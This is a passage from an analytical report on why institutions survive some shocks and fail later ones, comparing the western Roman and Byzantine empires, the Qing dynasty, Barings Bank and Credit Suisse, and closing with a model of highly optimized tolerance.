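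Constantius died in 421, and rival generals fought over his position. The Vandals defeated a Roman army in Spain, crossed to Africa, and captured Carthage in 439. They now held the richest provinces in the west and the port that supplied Rome with grain.

These losses weakened the army by reducing tax revenue. Heather's *Visigoths and the fall of Rome* uses a Roman list of army units from about 420 to show that the west had lost about 40 per cent of its field army units in the previous 25 years. The government replaced them by reclassifying frontier garrisons as field troops, which was cheaper than recruiting. Imperial laws also suggest that the government commonly cut taxes in war-damaged provinces by up to 90 per cent for five years or more.

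A hypothetical example shows why this was so dangerous. Suppose ten provinces each pay 10 units of tax, and the court and its officials have a fixed cost of 30, leaving 70 for the army. If an enemy takes one province and fighting cuts the taxes of two others by 90 per cent, revenue falls by 28 per cent, from 100 to 72, but the army's budget falls by 40 per cent, from 70 to 42. If the smaller army then loses another province that was still paying in full, its budget drops to 32.

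Aetius, the west's leading general from the 430s until 454, won many victories in Gaul but didn't have enough good troops to fight on two fronts. In 441 the eastern empire gave up an attempt to retake Africa because the Huns were attacking its own territory. East and west sent a far larger fleet in 468, but the Vandals wrecked it with fire ships. In a Spectator review of Heather's book on the fall of Rome, Ian Garrick-Mason calls this the last rescue attempt. In 476 the army in Italy revolted over pay. Its commander, Odoacer, deposed the young emperor Romulus Augustulus and sent the imperial regalia to Constantinople.

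### Invasion or civil war?

Heather thinks outsiders were the main cause of the western Empire's fall. In his view, the Huns set off two surges of migration, in about 376–380 and 405–408, that brought in too many armed groups too quickly. By 440 these groups had merged into two large alliances, the Visigoths in southern Gaul and the Vandals in Africa. According to History & Policy, which makes much the same case, each alliance combined three groups of more than 10,000 warriors, while first-century Germanic groups could field a few thousand men at most. Four centuries of trading with Rome, fighting it and receiving its subsidies had helped make its neighbours richer, more numerous and better organised.

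Some historians reply that the Romans chose to let these people in. Heather finds that only two of the groups that entered between about 375 and 420 had permission: one of the Gothic groups of 376, and the first Anglo-Saxons, who came in three boats and numbered perhaps 100. He adds that Rome signed its treaties with the Goths only after fighting them.

Halsall argues that the western empire fell mainly because of Roman politics. The empire as a whole had at least 400,000 well-equipped soldiers, and he thinks no barbarian confederacy could have threatened its existence. But the political system needed an able adult emperor, based near the frontier, who shared out offices and favours among regional elites. Honorius was a child and later an ineffective adult, and he held court in Italy. Landowners in Gaul and Britain lost access to power, and usurpers found support there. The Rhine was largely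 unguarded in 406, apparently because Roman commanders had withdrawn its troops to fight one another.

Halsall also questions how foreign the barbarians were. By 440 most of their leaders had grown up inside the empire, and they wanted Roman commands and marriages into the imperial family. They tended to call themselves kings only when they didn't get these. His talk *Why do we need the barbarians* (2011) gives the Vandals as an example. Their raids stopped in 442, when the king's son became engaged to the daughter of the emperor Valentinian III, and began again when Valentinian was murdered in 455. Over the next 21 years, nine emperors tried to rule the west, and nearly every regional faction put its own candidate on the throne at some point.

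We can't tell from the army list whether invaders or other Roman armies destroyed the missing 40 per cent of units, because the units disappeared between about 395 and 420, when Roman armies were fighting both. Halsall's example is good evidence of what the Vandal kings wanted, but the court had lost control of Africa's revenue whether or not the Vandals were raiding Italy.

The two accounts are easier to combine than the debate suggests. Heather concedes that the invaders could not have overwhelmed just any empire, and History & Policy concedes that Rome could have dealt with each group if it had come alone. The civil wars that Halsall emphasises did lasting harm because armed outsiders were there to exploit them. A united west would probably have beaten the invaders, and without them a divided west would probably have reunited under whoever won, as it had several times before. Heather has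 the better explanation of what had changed since the third century, because civil war was an old Roman problem, while large armies that stayed inside the empire under their own leaders were new. Halsall may still be right about why the Romans handled this change so badly.

### Climate and disease

The classicist Kyle Harper (not the Harper who studied the survival of civilisations) gives nature a much larger role. In Smithsonian magazine's *How Climate Change and Plague Helped Bring Down the Roman Empire*, he argues that warm, wet and stable weather helped the empire grow, and that its crowded towns and long trade routes then spread disease. He identifies three great epidemics: the Antonine plague of the second century, the Plague of Cyprian in the third, and bubonic plague in the sixth. The climate was most unstable in the sixth century, when volcanic eruptions brought on at least 150 years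 of cold.

Eruptions and epidemics are a weak explanation for the fall of the west because of their timing. The eruptions and the bubonic plague came about two generations after 476. The Antonine plague and the Plague of Cyprian came long before, and the rural population had recovered by the fourth century. Drought on the steppe is a more promising link, because it may have pushed the Huns towards Europe. *Barbarigenesis and the collapse of complex societies* lists a drought in the 300s as a possible reason for their move west, but puts question marks beside both the drought and the move. Salon's *Climate change may have encouraged the Huns to invade Europe* (2022) reports on a paper that connects several dry decades with the Hun raids of the 430s to 450s. By then Rome had lost most of Spain and was losing Africa.

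Other historians dispute Harper's evidence too. Haldon, Elton and colleagues (2018), in *Plagues, climate change, and the end of an empire*, a three-part reply to his book, criticise his handling of written sources and climate data. On the Plague of Cyprian, they point out that papyri, the everyday documents that survive from Egypt, contain no matching signs of a catastrophe. Bresson (2020), in *Fates of Romes*, is more favourable. He rejects Harper's natural determinism but thinks ancient historians can no longer leave out climate and disease.

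### Why the eastern empire survived a bigger loss

The eastern empire had the same institutions as the west and also had weak rulers. Theodosius II became emperor in 408 at the age of seven and cared mainly about theology. But *Bed-hopping and coup-plotting*, in the London Review of Books, describes many bureaucrats around him whose prosperity depended more on the imperial system than on any particular emperor. In the west, generals competed to control the child on the throne. This suggests that a child emperor was less dangerous than the lack of anyone else with a reason to hold the state together.

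The eastern empire faced its hardest test later, when Arab armies conquered Syria and Egypt, its richest provinces, between 634 and 642. Within roughly a decade, it lost about two thirds of its territory and up to three quarters of its revenue. In the invented example above, a state that lost three quarters of its revenue could not pay for its court, let alone an army. The eastern empire survived by changing what it had to pay for and how it paid.

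The historian John Haldon's *The Empire That Would Not Die* (2016) gives several mutually reinforcing reasons for the eastern Roman Empire's survival. One is geography, because the empire had shrunk to a compact core, with Constantinople behind its triple walls and Anatolia (most of modern Turkey) behind the Taurus mountains. A smaller empire was cheaper to run, and local leaders organised much of its defence at little cost to the centre.

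Those leaders also had strong reasons to stay loyal. As the old cities declined, a new elite rose through the army, the administration and the church, and its members owed their rank to the emperor. People also increasingly thought of the empire and the Orthodox Christian community as the same thing, which strengthened their loyalty. In fifth-century Gaul, by contrast, a landowner could keep his estates by making an agreement with a Gothic king. Loyalty was also weaker in the eastern empire's outlying provinces. The governor of Africa declared himself emperor in 646 or 647, and Arab raiders killed him the next year.

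The state was also lucky. Pollen from lake beds shows that farming shrank in the parts of Anatolia where the fighting was worst, but that grain and livestock, which soldiers and the capital needed, made up more of what remained. Parts of Anatolia were also wetter than usual at the time, which favoured these products. The empire's main enemy, the Caliphate, had civil wars of its own.

The eastern state had coped well with an earlier shock, the bubonic plague that reached Constantinople in 542. The emperor Justinian put an official called Theodorus in charge of burying the dead and gave him money to hire workers. Grain shipments from Egypt dropped but were back to normal within five years, as Haldon, Eisenberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Lessons from the past, policies for the future*. They also doubt the enormous death tolls that some historians accept. The daily figures of one eyewitness,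 Procopius, add up to 675,000 deaths in a city of perhaps 500,000. Several decades later the Persians conquered Egypt, and the shipments stopped altogether. The state's centuries of experience with shipwrecks and spoiled cargoes had prepared its officials for an epidemic, but they could not replace the province and had to look for grain elsewhere.

Any explanation of this kind relies partly on hindsight. Arab forces tried several times to take Constantinople, most dangerously in 716–718. If they had succeeded, historians might well have blamed the empire's heavy dependence on one city. The comparison with the west is still useful, because the eastern empire survived losing most of its revenue while its elites still needed the state and it could defend its remaining territory.

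### How the Qing survived the nineteenth century

The Qing were Manchus from the northeast who took Beijing in 1644 and governed a mostly Han Chinese population. From the 1790s the dynasty went through one crisis after another.

| Crisis | What the court relied on | What it gave up or owed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| White Lotus revolt, 1796–1804 | Silver reserves and local militias | Most of the reserves |
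| First Opium War, 1839–42 | Concessions to Britain | Hong Kong, five open ports, an indemnity |
| Taiping war, 1850–64 | Provincial armies, a new trade tax, Western weapons and officers | Control over many troops and much revenue |
| Second Opium War, 1856–60 | Concessions to Britain and France | More open ports, more indemnities |
| War with Japan, 1894–95 | Foreign loans | Taiwan, and customs revenue pledged to lenders |
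| Boxer war, 1899–1901 | Concessions to eleven foreign powers | An indemnity of 450 million taels of silver |

The White Lotus revolt, a religious uprising in the mountains of central China, exposed the weakness of the regular army. Local landowners and officials helped end it by building forts and raising militias. The war cost more than 100 million taels of silver (a tael was about 37 grams), more than the central treasury had in reserve when the fighting began.

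The Taiping war was far worse, with common estimates of 20 million or more dead. The rebels' leader, Hong Xiuquan, had repeatedly failed the civil service examinations and came to believe that he was the younger brother of Jesus. His followers took Nanjing in 1853 and held it for eleven years. When the regular troops failed again, the court turned to Zeng Guofan, an official who was at home in Hunan province to mourn his mother. Zeng picked commanders he trusted, they picked their own officers, and the officers recruited men from their home districts. Many officers were scholars who had passed the examinations, and they were defending a social order that the Taipings meant to abolish.

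Zeng's army needed money that Beijing didn't have. In 1853 officials began to collect a new tax, the likin, on goods in transit and in shops. It started at about 1 per cent and soon spread to most of the country, and the provinces largely controlled it. Armies built on Zeng's model recaptured Nanjing in 1864 and put down other revolts over the next decade.

The dynasty recovered, but it now depended on governors who could raise troops and taxes for themselves. In 1900, the court declared war on the foreign powers in support of the Boxers, an anti-foreign movement in northern China, and the leading governors in the south ignored its order to fight. Their refusal probably helped the dynasty by keeping the fighting out of the richest provinces, but it also showed that they could defy the court.

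### Reforms that helped the opposition

After 1901 the Qing court tried to build a modern state, partly modeled on Japan. It planned 36 divisions of modern troops, new schools, elected assemblies and national railways. These were reasonable responses to military defeat, but several gave money, weapons or a public platform to people who turned against the dynasty.

The new armies sought literate men, and revolutionaries enlisted to recruit fellow soldiers. Provincial assemblies first met in 1909. Few men had enough property or education to vote, and most members came from the gentry, the local elite whose rank came from the examinations. The assemblies gave these men a legal place to meet and organise across provinces. In 1910 they petitioned for a national parliament, and the court promised one for 1913. But the cabinet it appointed in May 1911 had a Manchu majority and included several princes,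 which convinced many reformers that the court did not intend to share power.

In the same month the court nationalised the main railway lines and borrowed from foreign banks to build them. In the southwestern province of Sichuan, a local company had raised money for its railway through a levy on land, so many landowners were shareholders. The government offered them less than they had paid in. Strikes and a tax boycott followed, and in September the governor arrested the leaders, including the head of the provincial assembly. His soldiers fired on the crowd that came to protest.

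The court sent troops to Sichuan from neighbouring Hubei, which weakened the garrison at Wuchang, Hubei's capital. On 9 October a bomb that revolutionaries were making went off by accident, and the police found lists of members. Soldiers in the new army mutinied the next day, before the police could arrest them. The head of Hubei's assembly joined the new government, and within about seven weeks most provinces in China proper had declared independence, often with their assemblies taking part.

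The court was also poorly led. The Empress Dowager Cixi, who had dominated it for decades, died in 1908 and left a two-year-old emperor, Puyi, and an inexperienced regent. The regent soon dismissed Yuan Shikai, who had built the best of the new armies. The Qing had won the Taiping war under a child emperor in the 1860s, so Puyi's age need not have been fatal, but the earlier court had kept its ablest generals.

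### What happened when the examinations ended

The court's decision to end the civil service examinations is the only one of these reforms whose effect on the revolution anyone has measured closely. About two million men registered for each entry-level examination, and about 30,000 (1.5 per cent) passed. Those who passed joined the lower gentry, were exempt from taxes and corporal punishment, and could earn a living by teaching, assisting officials or managing local affairs. Rich families had an advantage, but a poor man with land or help from his clan could try as often as he liked.

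In January 1904 the court approved a plan to phase out the examinations over ten years. Japan then defeated Russia, and Chinese reformers gave much of the credit to Japan's schools. On 2 September 1905 Cixi ended the examinations at all levels. The memorandum she endorsed admitted that China had too few modern schools and teachers, and that training people in the new way would take more than ten years. Students could now earn similar titles by studying abroad, but few ordinary families could afford it.

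*Elite Recruitment and Political Stability* (Bai and Jia, 2016) examines whether revolutionary activity grew most in the areas that lost the most opportunities. Every prefecture, the level of government below the province, had a fixed quota of places in the entry-level examination. Officials had set the quotas mainly by administrative rank, in steps such as 8, 12, 15 or 20 for each county, so the number of places per person varied widely. The quotas changed only once after 1724, during the Taiping war, when the court could still reward loyalty with examination places and raised the quotas to encourage people to contribute to the fight.

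The researchers traced 1,277 members of revolutionary groups between 1900 and 1906 to their home prefectures. They then estimated, for 262 prefectures,

R = β · ln(quota per person) · After + controls + prefecture effects + year effects.

R is 1 if anyone from the prefecture joined a revolutionary group that year, and 0 otherwise. "After" is 1 for 1905 and 1906, and 0 for earlier years. The prefecture effects remove lasting differences between places, and the year effects remove changes that affected the whole country equally. β therefore measures whether the gap in revolutionary participation between high-quota and low-quota prefectures widened when the examinations ended.

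In a 2015 draft, Bai and Jia report that about twice the quota per person was associated with an increase of 7.7 percentage points in the chance that a prefecture produced a revolutionary in a given year. The average chance was 16 per cent. Prefectures with twice the quota per person were also about 5 points more likely to have an early uprising in 1911, against an average of 15 per cent.

Bai and Jia checked whether high-quota prefectures were more rebellious or more exposed to new ideas. They found no widening gap between high- and low-quota prefectures before 1905, and no link between quotas and the Boxer uprising. Places that sent more students to Japan did produce more revolutionaries, but this effect was no stronger after 1905 than before. Bai and Jia's main result also held when they used two sources of variation in quotas that should have had little to do with politics in 1905. One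 was the number of small rivers in a prefecture for a given total length of river, since counties tended to form around rivers and each county brought its own quota. The other was a short-run change in examination success before 1425, when the quota system began.

The Boxer test is weak evidence about whether educated men in high-quota prefectures were already discontented, because most Boxers were landless peasants. The largest group, the Revolutionary Alliance, also allows only a short comparison, since it was founded in August 1905, only weeks before the examinations ended. Bai and Jia show that quotas did not predict who joined in July and August but did predict who joined later. However, only a quarter of that year's recruits had joined by 2 September, so a link in the earlier months would have been harder to detect.

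Comparing prefectures also can't show how much abolishing the examinations added to revolutionary feeling across China, because the year effects absorb anything that rose everywhere at once. There is good evidence that lost prospects turned some young men into revolutionaries, but it doesn't show that the dynasty would have survived if it had kept the examinations. Hu Hanmin, a leading revolutionary, thought it might have. He later asked who would have followed the revolution if the examinations had continued.

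### Were the last shocks bigger?

Judged by territory lost, the crisis that ended the western Roman Empire was probably no worse than the one Rome survived in the third century. In 271 the emperor Aurelian controlled neither Gaul and Britain nor Syria and Egypt, and the Persians had recently captured one of his predecessors. But he had only two rival states to defeat, and each had a single ruler whose defeat brought back a whole region. Fifth-century emperors faced Visigoths, Vandals, Sueves and Burgundians as well as Roman rebels, and defeating one of them left the others in place.

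The western empire also had fewer ways left to raise money in the fifth century. In the third century, emperors could still debase a silver coinage, take over the towns' funds and raise taxes. By 400, they were already using these measures or had exhausted them. No imperial budget survives, so historians have to infer this from laws, army lists and the government's desperate search for revenue in the 440s. Tainter bases his general theory of collapse partly on the rising cost of responding to such crises.

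The contrast is much sharper for the Qing. A few thousand soldiers mutinied at Wuchang, while the Taipings had held a large part of the Yangtze valley for a decade. By the end of November 1911, northern troops had retaken two of the three cities at the centre of the revolt. But long-term foreign pressure was greater than in the 1850s. The indemnity owed to Japan after 1895 was more than twice the central government's yearly revenue, and the Boxer indemnity was more than four times that revenue. Anyone who counts those debts as part of the last shock could fairly call it larger.

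Luck may partly explain the Qing dynasty's fall. Revolutionaries had tried many small uprisings before 1911, and the government had crushed most of them. If each of ten such attempts had a 1 in 10 chance of setting off a general revolt, there was a 65 per cent chance that at least one would do so. But how quickly the provinces left suggests that the dynasty had lost support. Scholars had raised armies to save it in the 1850s, but in 1911 many men of the same class sat in the assemblies that declared independence.

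The court recalled Yuan Shikai because the northern army would fight for him. He used the army's victories to bargain with the court and the revolutionaries, and agreed to support a republic if he could be its president. Puyi abdicated on 12 February 1912, when the best army in China was still nominally his.

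## Why did Barings and Credit Suisse fail after surviving earlier panics?

Barings, a London merchant bank, nearly collapsed in 1890, recovered, and then failed over a single weekend in February 1995, after more than 230 years in business. Credit Suisse, founded in 1856, came through the 2008 financial crisis without state capital but lost its independence in March 2023 after five days of emergency talks. Official inquiries examined both failures, so the banks' last days are much better documented than those of the western Roman Empire.

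A bank in trouble can draw on its capital, which is what it owns minus what it owes, and on the willingness of depositors and other lenders to leave their money in the bank. Suppose a bank owes depositors 100 and has 25 in cash and 80 in loans, so its capital is 5. If depositors withdraw 50 over several years, the bank can pay them from its cash and from loan repayments. If they want the 50 this week, its cash covers only half, and it has to sell loans to raise the other 25. Buyers found that quickly might pay only 75 per cent of what the loans are worth, so the bank must sell about 33 of loans. It loses about 8, which is more than its capital, so it is insolvent. A central bank can prevent this by lending the bank 25, if it is confident that borrowers will repay the bank's loans.

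### Barings and Argentina

Barings helped channel £140 million into Argentina between 1885 and 1890, according to White's *Rescuing a SIFI, Halting a Panic* (2016). (A SIFI is a systemically important financial institution, one whose failure would endanger others.) The money fed inflation, and Argentina fell into a debt crisis after a bad harvest and a coup. Barings was left with £8.3 million of Argentine securities that it could sell only at a heavy loss. It had borrowed quietly from many lenders to buy them, and by the end of October 1890 it owed £15.7 million against assets of £20 million. If the Argentine securities had lost a little over half their book value, Barings would have had no capital left.

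On Saturday 8 November, two Barings partners met William Lidderdale, the governor of the Bank of England. The government refused to support an insolvent firm. Barings might need a loan of £8 million to £9 million, and the Bank's gold reserve was down to £10.8 million. The Chancellor offered to suspend the rule that tied banknotes to gold, but Lidderdale feared the announcement would start a run on the pound as well as on the banks. Instead, he obtained £3 million of gold from the Banque de France and £1.5 million from Russia.

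A week after the first meeting, the Bank of England announced that it would advance £7.5 million to pay Barings' debts as they fell due. Other banks had agreed to share any losses over the next four years, and their guarantee fund reached £17.1 million. Some of the largest guarantees came from banks whose careless lending had let Barings get into trouble. A reader's comment under White's post, which cites the historian John Clapham, adds that the Bank refused to lend until the others had promised to cover its losses. The guarantee was modelled on one that the Banque de France had organised in 1889 for a Paris bank that had backed a failed attempt to corner the copper market.

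The rescuers split Barings in two. A new limited company took over the profitable business of financing trade, and the old firm kept the Argentine securities, which the Bank of England managed. The partners had unlimited liability, so they had to give up their investments, houses and furniture. This covered most of the losses, and the guarantors never had to pay.

In this report's terms, 1890 was as much a transformation as a recovery, because the old partnership went into liquidation and a new company took over its name and business. Barings also depended on rivals who feared what its failure would do to them and could estimate roughly how much they were risking. The Argentine securities could not fall below zero, so losses on them could not exceed £8.3 million, less than half the guarantee fund.

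### The hidden losses in Singapore

In 1995 the losses came from one trader, Nick Leeson, who ran a Barings subsidiary in Singapore. He was supposed to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges by buying a contract on one and selling it on the other, so that market moves had little effect. Instead he bet on which way the market would move. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) reports that early that year he had bought futures that would pay if Japanese shares rose, sold futures that would pay if Japanese bonds fell, and sold options that would cost Barings heavily if share prices moved sharply. From mid-January shares fell, at times steeply, and bond prices rose.

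The Independent's *Financial Disasters Of Our Time* describes how Leeson hid his losses in an account numbered 88888. The losses had passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, and they reached £827 million by 27 February 1995. Closing the positions brought the total to £927 million, while Barings had capital of about £350 million. A quarter of the final loss came in one day. Barings' draft accounts for 1994 showed a profit of £102 million but left out £185 million of that year's losses, so the bank had lost about £83 million.

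The official inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), blamed Nick Leeson's unauthorised trading and serious failures of control. The Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, summarised its findings to Parliament that July (Hansard, 1995). Leeson ran the office that processed his own trades. Barings' internal auditors recommended in 1994 that this stop, but the bank failed to act. Barings' London office sent him money without checking what it was for. On paper the bank was lending clients more than £300 million to trade with, but it held only about £31 million of their collateral. Managers also failed to question how a trade with almost no risk could make such large profits, and throughout 1994 nobody accepted responsibility for supervising him.

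The Bank of England made mistakes too. In 1993 it informally excused Barings from having to give notice before putting more than a quarter of its capital at risk in one place, and it took almost two years to reimpose the limit. The inquiry could not determine whether this contributed to the collapse. It also could not establish Leeson's motives or whether he had acted alone, because he declined to co-operate and legal obstacles kept some documents in Singapore. Its findings about London are firmer because they rest largely on information that Barings' managers had but didn't examine.

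*The Puzzling Persistence of Financial Crises* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2024) describes fraud as magnifying losses that began for another reason. People who manage other people's money lose some of it, hide the loss, and take bigger risks to win it back. Leeson's case only partly fits this pattern, because his trading was unauthorised almost from the start.

### Why the banks could not rescue Barings again

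By the morning of Saturday 25 February, a Bank of England team was going through the paperwork, and the known loss grew as they read. South China Morning Post's *The final bid to save Barings* reports that investigators in Singapore then found options that added at least £200 million, bringing the total to at least £585 million. The rescuers had until the Asian markets opened on Monday, when it was still Sunday night in London.

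According to Hansard, Clarke told the House of Commons on Monday that British banks had been ready to supply all the capital Barings needed, but only if someone capped the losses still to come. Nobody agreed to do so, and Clarke ruled out using public money for this.

Barings was hard to rescue because losses on options like Leeson's have no fixed limit, whereas a bond's owner can lose only what the bond is worth. Closing such positions means trading in large volumes with other traders who know the seller has no choice. The rescuers also didn't know exactly how many contracts there were, and Gordon Brown, speaking for the opposition, mentioned anything from 15,000 to 40,000. A group of banks that covered the roughly £600 million of losses known by the end of the weekend would have had to find about £300 million more, nearly as much as Barings' entire capital. The Dutch bank ING bought Barings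 for £1 about a week later, when the size of the loss was much clearer.

The same kind of rescue worked for Barings in 1890 and failed in 1995, although the Bank of England and the City's banks were willing to help both times. In 1890 they could cap the loss and wait years for the assets to be sold.

### Credit Suisse after 2008

Credit Suisse lost 8.2 billion Swiss francs in 2008, its worst result until then, but unlike its main Swiss rival, UBS, it needed no government support. UBS took over Credit Suisse fifteen years later, even though the way the two banks came through the 2008 crisis had made Credit Suisse look like the safer one.

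FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), a report by the Swiss financial regulator, traces Credit Suisse's decline through a series of scandals and half-finished reforms. The bank repeatedly announced that it would shrink its investment bank, whose profits were erratic, but never did so consistently. It paid penalties for helping American clients evade tax and became entangled in a loan scandal in Mozambique. In 2019 it emerged that the bank had put some of its own executives under surveillance. In March 2021 its client Greensill collapsed, a finance company whose loans Credit Suisse had packaged into funds for its customers. Another client, the investment firm Archegos, collapsed the same month and cost the bank about $5 billion.

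Credit Suisse recovered from each crisis partly by asking shareholders for more money. It raised about 6 billion francs under a plan announced in 2015, 4 billion in 2017 and another 4 billion in late 2022. Between 2019 and 2021 it also spent 1.6 billion buying back shares, which reduced the capital available to absorb losses. The share price fell from 96 francs in 2007 to 2.76 at the end of 2022, when the bank's market value was a quarter of its book value. At that price, raising new capital was very expensive for the existing owners.

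FINMA's annual figures for 2012 to 2022 add up to a net loss of about 1.9 billion francs. Over the same years the bank paid 31.7 billion in bonuses and other variable pay, according to the Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024). (The committee puts the total loss at 32.3 billion, which can't be reconciled with the yearly results that FINMA printed.)

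Supervisors saw many of Credit Suisse's problems. Between 2018 and 2022 FINMA carried out 108 inspections at the bank and listed 382 points that needed action, 113 of them high-risk or critical. But FINMA also made the bank look stronger than it was by agreeing in 2017 to let the group's main operating company disregard a coming change in how Swiss law valued subsidiaries. The parliamentary inquiry found that without this "regulatory filter" the company's capital ratio would have dropped from 10 per cent at the end of 2019 to 5 per cent by the third quarter of 2022, well below the minimum. According to a press release from the Swiss Parliament (2024), the bank's leaders were to blame, and the inquiry found no misconduct by the authorities that caused the crisis. But it also concluded that the filter had let Credit Suisse avoid raising capital when doing so would have been easier.

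### From the October run to the last five days

At the start of October 2022, an Australian journalist tweeted that a major international bank was on the brink. Many people thought this meant Credit Suisse. Its shares fell 11 per cent on 3 October, and customers soon withdrew more than 100 billion francs. By 22 December the outflow was about 130 billion. FINMA calls this a "digital bank run" because news spread online and customers could move money without queuing at a branch.

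Credit Suisse survived that run because it had entered the autumn with large cash reserves. It then had five months to win customers back. Before the end of the year, it held off three times from drawing emergency loans from the Swiss National Bank, partly because it feared how the news would look. The central bank doubted that such loans would solve the problem, arguing that they help when confidence vanishes suddenly but can't repair trust that has eroded over years.

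The authorities used the time to prepare. They discussed a takeover by UBS as early as October, and at the end of December FINMA told Credit Suisse to get ready for a sale.

In March 2023 several American regional banks failed. Credit Suisse had no links to them, but its shares fell sharply along with those of other European banks. On 15 March the chairman of Credit Suisse's largest shareholder, Saudi National Bank, said that it would invest no more. At noon the Swiss authorities agreed that they needed a solution by Sunday evening, before markets reopened. At four o'clock they met representatives of UBS, whose chairman gave them a page of conditions. At about nine Credit Suisse applied for emergency loans.

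The next day the government created by decree a new kind of emergency loan, which let the central bank lend to Credit Suisse under a federal guarantee. The Financial Stability Board, which co-ordinates financial regulators internationally, had recommended such an arrangement in 2016. FINMA and the central bank had wanted it in place by 2018, but the government had put it off. On Sunday 19 March the authorities announced that UBS would take over Credit Suisse.

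### The plan that nobody used

After 2008, Switzerland wrote rules so that a large bank could fail without a public rescue. Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) reports that Credit Suisse got full marks for its planning only months before it failed. FINMA, the Swiss regulator, had rehearsed part of the plan with American and British regulators in November, and the orders to carry out the plan were ready to sign on 19 March.

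Under the plan, shareholders would have lost everything, as would the owners of AT1 bonds, which pay high interest because a bank can write them off in a crisis. Another class of bonds would have turned into shares. These steps would have raised the group's capital by about 73 billion francs. FINMA would also have replaced the chairman and required the bank to change its strategy.

However, the plan would not have produced any cash. It was designed mainly to repair a bank that had lost too much capital, but customers were leaving Credit Suisse even though it met its capital requirements. The state would have had to guarantee large loans whether it chose a restructuring by official order or a takeover by UBS. FINMA also thought that the takeover would restore confidence at once and that the restructuring might not. Nobody had restructured a bank of this size in that way, and markets were already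 nervous. If the takeover failed, the bonds could still absorb losses, whereas a failed restructuring would leave bankruptcy as the only option.

These reasons are plausible, though FINMA helped to make the decision and its report is partly a defence of it. One of them, that nobody had tried the plan on a large bank, would apply just as well next time, because regulators who refuse to use the plan for that reason leave it untested. The Expert Group on Banking Stability, whose report the Swiss finance ministry published, concluded that the episode had raised questions about whether the whole system of rules was viable.

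In the takeover, shareholders received some UBS shares, while FINMA had Credit Suisse write off about 16 billion francs of AT1 bonds, even though bondholders normally rank ahead of shareholders. A FINMA official quoted in The Swiss Times' *FINMA wants new instruments after CS crisis* pointed out that bonds paying 9 per cent in good times carry a risk of total loss in bad times. In October 2025 Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court ruled the write-off unlawful, partly because the bank had still met its capital requirements, and FINMA appealed.

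### Was speed the cause?

| Crisis | How long the weakness built up | Emergency talks | Time allowed for repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barings, 1890 | About five years | 7 days | Four-year guarantee |
| Barings, 1995 | About two and a half years | 3 days | None |
| Credit Suisse, autumn 2022 | More than a decade | Nearly three months | Five months until the next run |
| Credit Suisse, March 2023 | The same | 5 days | None |

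The talks that saved Barings in 1890 took only two days longer than those that ended Credit Suisse. But the guarantee from the other banks gave Barings four years to sell its bad assets, while the emergency loans of March 2023 kept Credit Suisse going only until the weekend.

The speed of the last run seems to explain how Credit Suisse failed more than why it did. Customers of other European banks could move their money just as fast in March 2023, but none of those banks needed a similar rescue. Credit Suisse's business was also shrinking before the run. Its revenue fell by 34 per cent between 2021 and 2022, from 22.7 billion francs to 14.9 billion, while its running costs fell by only 5 per cent and exceeded revenue by more than 3 billion in 2022. In late November that year, the finance minister and the heads of the central bank and FINMA already thought a turnaround unlikely. A slower run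 would probably have ended in a sale too.

Speed still affected how Credit Suisse's failure was resolved. The bank had given FINMA a list of four possible buyers in January, but by March only UBS could act over a weekend, which strengthened UBS's bargaining position. The authorities had also not finished comparing the costs of their options. Some of the haste was avoidable, because Credit Suisse could have arranged in advance to borrow more from the central bank but did not.

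Barings, by contrast, had not lost the trust of its customers and lenders. If anything, its managers had trusted one employee too much. Speed mattered more here, because the losses were small enough for the bank to survive until early February 1995. If Barings had discovered them at New Year, it would have lost about £200 million of its £350 million in capital. Even so, the auditors had warned the bank in August 1994, which left it six months to give the paperwork to someone else, who would have had a good chance of finding the account.

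### What the buyers took over

Both banks failed in the sense used here because they lost their independence, but new owners continued most of their services to customers. Barings' deposits, most of which seem to have belonged to other banks and institutions, were frozen on the Monday after the collapse. ING's purchase then averted much larger losses, though some investors in Barings lost money. Credit Suisse's depositors kept access to their accounts throughout, and its failure did not bring down other banks. But its takeover needed public support, including more than 88 billion francs in emergency loans from the central bank in March.

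A rescue of this kind needs a buyer big enough to take on the losses. ING was much larger than Barings, and UBS was larger than Credit Suisse. UBS is now Switzerland's only global bank of that size, and no other Swiss bank is large enough to take it over.

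## Can successful adaptation create the weakness that a later shock exposes?

The takeover of Credit Suisse ended one emergency but may make the next one harder to handle. The Greenland Norse may also have eased one problem while creating another when they came to depend on a single seal hunt, and the Qing court may have done the same when it let provincial officials raise their own armies. If remedies often create new weaknesses, a long record of recovery is less reassuring than it looks, because the recoveries may have helped make the next shock dangerous.

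Such patterns are easy to find in hindsight, because almost every failed institution once did something that later hurt it. A theory is more useful if it explains how a remedy produces a weakness, and if evidence could show it to be wrong. It is even more useful if it predicts which kind of shock will be fatal.

### Defences built for familiar threats

Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* explains one such theory with a model of a forest. The forest is a 32-by-32 grid in which each square either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one square. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring trees. Empty squares act as firebreaks. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees after the fire.

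Sparks are much more common near one corner. A planner who knows this, perhaps from records of past fires, starts with empty land and plants one tree at a time, always in the square that adds most to the expected yield. The resulting forest has many firebreaks near that corner and large unbroken stands where sparks rarely land. Its yield is above 0.9, much higher than random planting can achieve.

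The forest does well only while sparks keep landing in the usual places. If they start to land evenly across the grid, big fires become more common than small ones. A single tree growing in a firebreak can also let a fire through. The system copes very well with the disturbances its design allowed for but badly with flaws and surprises, a combination Carlson and Doyle call "highly optimized tolerance".

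An institution faces kinds of threat rather than squares on a grid, but Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, describe a more abstract version that suits it better. In simplified form, suppose a state has ten units of protection to divide between two threats. Its expected loss is

p₁/r₁ + p₂/r₂, with r₁ + r₂ = 10,

where p is how often each threat occurs, as a share of all shocks, and r is the protection against it. The loss is lowest when protection is proportional to the square root of frequency. If the frequencies are 0.99 and 0.01, the best split is therefore about 10 to 1, or 9.1 units against the common threat and 0.9 against the rare one.

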